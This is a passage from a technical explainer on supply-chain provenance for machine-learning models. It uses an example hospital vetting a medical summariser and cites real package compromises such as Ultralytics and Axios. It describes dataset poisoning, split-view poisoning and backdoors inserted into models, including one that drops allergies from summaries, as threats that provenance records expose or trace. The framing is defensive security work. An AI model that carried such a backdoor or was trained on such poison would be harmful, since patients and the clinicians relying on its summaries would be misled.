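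#### When an ancestor turns out to be bad

Suppose Heron Lab did publish a record, and it lists a web dataset with the digest `e915`. A year later, researchers discover that somebody poisoned this dataset before its curator took the snapshot. Anyone with the records can now follow the digests forward:

| Artifact | Connection to the poisoned data | What its owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Heron-7B, `3e88` | Trained on `e915` | Investigate, then repeat the pretraining from a checkpoint that predates the poison, or from the start |
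| Quillmere Summariser, `c5d0` | Fine-tuned from `3e88` | Fine-tune a different base model |
| 4-bit version, `f26b` | Converted from `c5d0` | Convert the replacement |

A hospital that uses `f26b` can discover the connection on the day of the announcement and stop using the summariser until Quillmere has investigated. Without the pretraining record, the hospital would have to wait for Heron Lab to check its own files and disclose the problem, which Heron Lab may not want to do.

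Repair costs vary widely. Quillmere can cheaply repeat 57 steps of fine-tuning on another base model, although it will have to test the new summariser as thoroughly as the old one. Heron Lab may have to repeat months of pretraining. If it recorded the order of its documents and kept its checkpoints, it can resume from the last checkpoint saved before training reached the first poisoned document.

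A commitment to individual documents can exempt some models from this treatment. For example, Heron Lab may have removed a third of the dataset before training, including the poisoned documents. If it committed to the filtered version, it can prove that this version doesn't contain the known poisoned documents, so Quillmere need not replace its base model because of them. This works only if Heron Lab made the commitment before the poisoning was discovered and had no opportunity to falsify it.

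### Secrecy and private commitments

Publishers have reasons not to reveal their training data. Large companies consider it highly sensitive, and several face lawsuits over their use of copyrighted work. Quillmere's letters are medical documents. Yet a model's users need information about its data to find out whether an attack affects them.

More disclosure isn't always safer, either. A public list of web addresses tells an attacker which domains to buy, and split-view poisoning depends on exactly this information. If the law allowed curators to distribute the images themselves, users would not need to download them from domains that may have changed hands. A publisher can choose among several degrees of openness:

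| What the publisher releases | What outsiders can check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The complete dataset | Anything, including a search for unknown poison | Everything |
| A list of addresses and digests | Whether a download has changed; whether a bad source is on the list | The sources, including domains an attacker could buy |
| One digest of the dataset | Whether two records refer to the same data | Whether two models share a dataset |
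| A private commitment | Whether a particular item is in the committed set | The answer to each question |

The plain Merkle tree is not private enough for the last row. To prove that 40 is absent, Quillmere had to reveal that 31 and 58 are present. Someone could also guess the text of a short letter, compute its digest and recognise that digest in a proof for another letter. Meiklejohn and colleagues fix both leaks. The trainer uses a secret key to give each item a position that looks random, and can prove the position is correct without revealing the key. The trainer also adds a random number to each item before computing its digest, so guessing the text no longer helps. A proof then reveals whether the item is in the set but nothing about its neighbours.

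Even a proof that a certain discharge letter is in Quillmere's dataset can reveal too much, because it confirms that the patient was in hospital. Removing the names reduces the risk, but a doctor or relative who has the letter may still know whose it is. Quillmere should therefore give such proofs only to patients asking about their own letters, or to an investigator with a legal right to know.

Private commitments are better suited to copyright disputes and to investigations that follow the discovery of a poisoned document, because the person asking must already have the item. They cannot be used to search for undiscovered poison, which requires examining the data itself.

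## Deciding whether to accept a model

A provenance record protects people only if someone compares it with what they expected. SLSA's *Build*, the specification's guidance on verifying artifacts, recommends first checking that the record is genuine and belongs to the file, then comparing its contents with expectations. Checking the dependencies is an optional last step. A model's dependencies are too important to skip, and the recipient may need to check the records of several jobs.

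Suppose a hospital wants to use Quillmere's 4-bit summariser, `f26b`. It first lists the training platforms it trusts, with each platform's signing key and the highest Build Level the hospital will credit to it. This level can be lower than the operator claims. For example, the hospital can treat a platform advertised as Level 3 as Level 2.

### The procedure

For every release, the hospital then works through these steps:

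1. Verify the signature on the record, and confirm that this signer may sign for the platform in `builder.id`. Check that the document is a provenance record, because a signed test report would also have a valid signature.
2. Compute the digest of every file that the serving program will load, including scripts and prompt templates, and compare the result with the `subject`.
3. Compare the platform, repository, branch, `buildType` and remaining external parameters with the expectations.
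4. Find the source platform's signed summary for the recorded commit, and check the branch and Source Level.
5. Compare the base model, dataset and container with a list of approved versions, and the container's bill of materials with current advisories.
6. If the input was another model, repeat the procedure with that model's record.
7. Admit, quarantine or refuse the release.

The hospital should refuse a release when the evidence contradicts its expectations, as with an invalid signature, a digest that doesn't match or an unknown repository. It should quarantine a release when evidence is missing or unclear, such as when a source summary hasn't arrived or a new advisory may not apply. A quarantined model stays in storage that no service can read until somebody resolves the question. The hospital should admit a model by its digest, `f26b`, rather than its name, since the name will soon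 refer to a newer version.

Step 6 needs a stopping point. SLSA notes that a recipient who follows dependencies back will almost always need exceptions, because the chain eventually reaches something without a record, such as the compiler that built the compiler. The hospital decides to follow every model back to its pretraining but, for packages, to stop at the container. Heron Lab publishes no pretraining record, so the hospital approves Heron-7B as an exception for six months.

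### One release that passes and one that fails

Three months later Quillmere publishes a second version, `f9d4`. An engineer had trained it from the `experiment` branch, and the release team converted and signed it without noticing the branch. The table compares the two releases.

| What the hospital checks | Expected | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Quillmere's batch mode, Build Level 3 | Matches | Matches |
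| Files | The same digest as the `subject` | `f26b` matches | `f9d4` matches |
| Input to the conversion | A model with its own record | `c5d0` | `c1e7` |
| Repository | `quillmere/summariser` | Matches | Matches |
| Branch | `main` | `main` | `experiment` |
| Source summary | `main`, Source Level 4 | Found for `7c2e` | None for `main` |
| Base model and container | On the approved list, no open advisory | Matches | Matches |
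| Decision | | Admit | Refuse |

The branch appears only in the record for fine-tuning, the step before the conversion that produced the hospital's file. If the hospital had checked only the conversion record, it would have found nothing wrong and accepted the second release.

The source check gives a second warning. SLSA (2025) includes an example source summary for a commit of the JavaScript version of Sigstore, which lists the branches that contain the commit, the Source Level and the tool that checked it. A similar summary for the commit behind `c1e7` would list `experiment` but not `main`.

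Most mismatches like this one will be honest mistakes. The hospital should contact Quillmere through an address it already has, not one supplied with the new release. If Quillmere explains that the branch contained an urgent repair, the safer option is for Quillmere to have the repair reviewed, merge it into `main` and train again, which takes only 57 steps. Adding `experiment` to the hospital's permitted branches would also let in every later model trained from unreviewed code on that branch.

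### Setting expectations for the first time

The hospital has to learn the right values from somewhere before the first check. SLSA describes three approaches.

The producer, Quillmere, could put its repository, branch and platform in the contract and agree that two people must approve any change. This is the best choice for a hospital that buys a model, because the hospital can ask questions before it signs the contract. Quillmere has to send these details through a channel that an attacker with access to its hub account can't edit.

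The hospital can also accept the first version and compare every later one with it, an approach called trust on first use. This suits a free model from a publisher the hospital has no contact with. But if the first version was compromised, the hospital adopts the attacker's values as its standard and may raise a false alarm when the publisher returns to its usual process. Comparing several older releases before choosing the values reduces this risk.

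The third approach ties the package's name to its source repository, as the Go programming language does. The repository then holds all the other settings. A model hub could adopt the same rule, but a name like `quillmere/summariser-4bit` doesn't by itself show which repository the training code came from.

Each expectation should also allow a suitable amount of variation. Besides allowing a range of learning rates, the hospital could ignore the seed and accept any dataset version that Quillmere has announced. SLSA suggests imagining an attacker who can start training jobs and publish models but can't change the official repository. An expectation is too loose if this attacker could pass the checks by choosing an unusual parameter. An attacker on Quillmere's platform could start an official job with a different base model, so the hospital must restrict which base models it accepts.

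### When there is no record

A missing provenance record is suspicious only if there was reason to expect one. If Quillmere has supplied records for two years and its latest release has none, the hospital should refuse the release until Quillmere explains why. If a publisher has never supplied records, the hospital can't infer anything about a release from the lack of one.

#### Ultralytics, December 2024

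Ultralytics is a Python package for training and running image-recognition models. Attackers published four malicious versions in two rounds. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), by the package index PyPI, reports that the first round came through the project's real release workflow. The attackers had poisoned a cache that the workflow used, much as in the later TanStack attack, so these versions carried valid provenance records.

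Investigators could still tell from the records that the malicious packages hadn't come from a stolen upload token, so the malicious code had to be in the repository or have entered during the build. Socket reported that Jocher, the head of Ultralytics, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits objected that nothing had been bypassed, since the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. Woodruff was right, but his correction doesn't help a user who expected a valid record to mean a safe package.

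For the second round, the attackers used an old PyPI token that the workflow could still access. The project probably no longer needed the token, but nobody had revoked it. These versions had no attestations, and the repository had no matching activity. A user who required a record would have rejected the second round and accepted the first. PyPI expects missing records to become more useful as warnings once installation tools store where each package normally comes from.

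#### Axios, March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week according to Datadog Security Labs. According to the maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, the deception began about two weeks before the attack. Somebody posing as a company's founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The program he then installed gave the attacker control of the computer and access to his npm account.

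On 31 March the attacker published version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later. Each added a dependency that installed malware. npm removed both at 03:15 according to the maintainer's timeline, or at around 03:40 according to the security researchers.

Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares the npm registry's entries for the last genuine version and the first malicious one. Version 1.14.0 was published from the project's GitHub workflow through trusted publishing. Version 1.14.1 was published directly from the maintainer's account, which now had a different email address. VentureBeat (2026) adds that the malicious versions had no provenance and that npm had no rule to reject versions without it. Anyone who accepted only versions published through the project's usual workflow could have blocked 1.14.1 as soon as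 it was released. They also wouldn't have had to rely on public warnings, which the attacker was deleting from the project's GitHub page.

The same rule might not have stopped 0.30.4. Trusted publishing covered the 1.x versions, but the project still released 0.x versions with a long-lived token. If the earlier 0.x versions also lacked records, the malicious one would have looked normal. Techzine reports that the project has since begun phasing out long-lived credentials.

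#### Models that never had a record

If a model has never had a provenance record, the hospital can ask the publisher for one, choose another model, or have someone re-derive the published file if the inputs are available. If it decides to use the model anyway, it should verify the publisher's signature, pin the digest, and run the model on a machine without access to patient files or the internet. These precautions limit what malicious code can do, but they don't reveal a backdoor that makes the model leave a patient's allergies out of a summary. A doctor would still have to compare each summary with the original letter.

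### One checker for many users

Few hospitals have someone who can assess a training platform. If 300 hospitals each spent four hours checking Quillmere's release, they would spend 1,200 hours on the same work. Instead, one auditor can do it once and issue a verification summary that gives the policy the model met and its level. Each hospital's software then has to check the summary, which takes seconds. SLSA requires seven checks:

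1. The signature belongs to a key the hospital trusts.
2. The summary's subject is `f26b`.
3. The document is a verification summary and not some other attestation.
4. The auditor identified in the summary is the owner of that key.
5. The address in the summary is the one from which the hospital should fetch the model.
6. The result is `PASSED`, since an auditor can also sign a failure.
7. The verified levels include the one the hospital requires.

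The address stops someone from reusing a summary for another purpose. Suppose the auditor has also approved a research version that summarises letters in less detail. Its summary would be genuine and its digest would match, but the address would show that the auditor hadn't approved it as the hospital's production model.

A summary can also mark the Build Level as unevaluated. The hospital then relies entirely on the auditor's judgement, much as it would with an ordinary signature on a program. It should read the auditor's policy before accepting such summaries.

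Even a careful summary goes out of date. An auditor who approved `f26b` in March couldn't have known about an advisory published in June. The time of verification is an optional field, so the hospital should require it and reject summaries older than, say, a month. It also has to choose its auditors carefully, because SLSA warns that a summary offers no protection if the auditor is compromised. Someone who stole the auditor's key could get a malicious model into all 300 hospitals. For high-risk models, the hospitals could require summaries from two independent auditors.

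A hub could run the checks when a publisher uploads a model, which would protect users who never check anything themselves. SLSA recommends this wherever possible, but it doesn't help if somebody compromises the hub or alters the file on its way to the user. A monitoring service could instead check published models continuously, but its alerts are useful only if a person or a program acts on them.

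### How checking goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to accept any valid attestation. Anyone can train a harmful model on a respectable platform and receive an accurate, correctly signed record of it. The signature is only useful if the verifier also checks that the record lists the expected platform and repository. Those checks were not enough in the TanStack attack, where, as SLSA acknowledges, every expected value matched. A hospital that wants protection from that kind of attack has to require Build Level 3 and confirm that the platform meets it.

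Expectations can also be too broad. A rule that permits any repository under `quillmere/` will accept a model from an intern's experiment. People often introduce such rules after a false alarm, because widening the pattern is quicker than investigating. SLSA's sample configuration accepts every numbered version of a shared GitHub workflow. This is convenient when the workflow changes, but it would keep accepting builds from an old version with a known flaw.

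Another failure is to check one file and load a different one. The hospital might verify `f26b` on Monday, while its serving program downloads the latest version from the hub every time it restarts. If a machine restarts on Thursday, it may load a file that nobody has checked. The hospital should copy the accepted files to its own storage, have the serving program request them by digest, and compute the digest again when it loads them. The 4-bit weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes, so computing their digest would take at most about three seconds at the speeds Meiklejohn and colleagues measured.

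Exceptions cause trouble when nobody removes them. The leftover Ultralytics token and the token for Axios 0.x both kept an older publishing route open after the project had adopted a better one. A recipient's exceptions can cause the same problem. If the hospital accepts one urgent repair from Quillmere without a record and applies the exception to the model's name, every later release can also skip the record. Over several years, such exceptions could come to cover most of the hospital's models. Each exception should therefore cover a single digest and have an owner and an expiry date, and the model should no longer load once the exception expires.

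### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has enforced checks of this kind on its own programs for about a decade. Borg is the system that runs programs on its production machines, and Binary Authorization for Borg decides which programs may run there. Google built it because a dishonest employee, or an outsider who had taken over an employee's computer, might change production code alone. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, its policies require the following:

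- several people have reviewed and approved the code;
- an approved, hardened build system produced the program;
- the program's metadata identifies all its source code, so that an auditor can examine it;
- the build system recorded that metadata in a way that reveals tampering;
- nobody can change the configuration of a running service alone.

The last requirement covers a risk that a record for the program would not. An approved program can still do harm if someone starts it with different settings, just as an approved model can with a different prompt template.

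Google introduced the requirements gradually, in levels like those of SLSA, which grew out of this system. It also changed its infrastructure so that the hosted build service signs a detailed record by default and Borg checks that record before admitting a program. The white paper reports that thousands of teams comply with little extra work.

This is Google's account of its own system, but it shows that mandatory checks can work in a very large organisation. The hospital is in a harder position than Google, which controls the repositories, the build service and the machines that run the result, and so can change all of them together. SLSA describes use within one organisation as the easiest case, because nobody has to trust an outsider's claims. The evidence is also weaker for models than for ordinary programs, because Google was still adopting signed provenance for its models in April 2024.

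### How many publishers take part

The figure of under 2% for models with signed commits on Hugging Face comes from two studies, from 2023 and 2024, that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. The later study, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared Hugging Face with PyPI, Docker Hub and Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages. Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing. Maven Central requires signatures, so its publishers sign. PyPI made signatures optional, and its maintainers dropped support for that kind of signature in 2023 because there were so few and many could not be verified. The comparison suggests that a registry's rules strongly affect whether publishers sign.

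Both studies are older than the OpenSSF signing library of 2025, so they measure the use of GPG keys rather than the easier method. More recently, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined almost 5.9 billion commits in a large collection of public code and found that 17.59% were signed. Nearly 99% of the signatures used PGP, the standard that GPG implements, and only 0.02% used certificates of the kind Sigstore issues. The share of signed commits is not directly comparable with the share of signed models, but even programmers clearly still leave most of their commits unsigned.

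A larger obstacle to using provenance records is that many publishers don't disclose their inputs at all. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the tags of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% declared a training dataset, and 29.6% declared a base model. Some models have no base model to declare, and a publisher may describe the data in the model card without adding a tag. But the tags are unverified and take a minute to add, whereas a provenance record requires a suitable training platform. A hospital that insisted on full records for every model would therefore have very few public models to choose from. It has more influence over suppliers such as Quillmere, because it can make the record a condition of purchase.

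### Is it too early, and too expensive?

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model hubs can introduce signing without waiting for training frameworks to settle, and that their method adds little overhead. They are responding to the case against acting now, which is that other problems with open models may be more urgent, the tools and the ecosystem are still changing, and any workable solution may add too much overhead.

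The reply is convincing for signatures, which take seconds for a model of Heron-7B's size. It doesn't settle the cost of provenance, because a team may have to rebuild its training platform before it can produce a trustworthy record. For recipients, the main expense is staff time. Suppose the hospital uses 20 models, spends four hours setting expectations for each, and receives a new release of each one every month. If one release in ten is quarantined and takes three hours to investigate, staff will spend 80 hours on expectations and 72 on investigations in the first year. If half the releases are quarantined, the investigations will take 360 hours, and staff will probably start approving releases without reading the evidence.

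The hospital should therefore begin with checks that rarely produce false alarms, such as the platform, repository and branch, and add dependency checks for its riskiest models. Chuvakin (2025), writing for Google Cloud in *Same same but also different*, similarly warns that security measures seldom work if developers can't or won't use them. He suggests that teams with poorly documented models start by recording who trained a model, on which data and with which code. Such notes are weaker than a signed record, but the team will need the same facts when it produces one.

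### Attacks and the checks that bear on them

In the table, "prevented" means the control stops the attack before it affects a release, and "exposed" means a check reveals the attack before anyone loads the model. "Traceable" means the evidence only helps people find affected models after someone has discovered the attack. The last column assumes that the producer keeps a basic provenance record but nobody applies the control in the second column.

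| Attack | Most useful control | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the weights after release | Digest of every loaded file | Exposed | Missed |
| An engineer trains from a fork or the wrong branch | Expected repository and branch | Exposed | Traceable |
| A thief pushes code from a stolen account | Approval by two people | Prevented | Traceable |
| Two people approve disguised malicious code | Recorded commit | Traceable | Missed |
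| An intruder adds a commit through the Git server | Source summary signed on a separate system | Exposed | Traceable |
| A thief publishes with an old token | Refusing releases without the usual record | Exposed | Missed |
| Another job poisons the cache | Build Level 3 isolation | Prevented | Missed |
| An administrator alters a running job | Repeating the run on another platform | Exposed, if honest runs match exactly | Missed |
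| The storage system supplies the wrong letters | Log of each letter's digest | Exposed | Missed |
| A package contains a flaw nobody knows about yet | Container digest and bill of materials | Traceable | Missed |
| The job downloads undeclared data | Sandbox without network access | Prevented | Missed |
| Someone replaces an image after a curator indexed it | Curator's digest, checked before training | Prevented | Traceable |
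| Someone poisons a dataset before the snapshot | Recorded dataset digest | Traceable | Missed |
| A conversion service inserts a backdoor | Repeating the conversion | Exposed | Missed |
| A different file replaces the accepted one | Digest check at every load | Exposed | Missed |
| The publisher intends harm | None of these checks | Missed | Missed |
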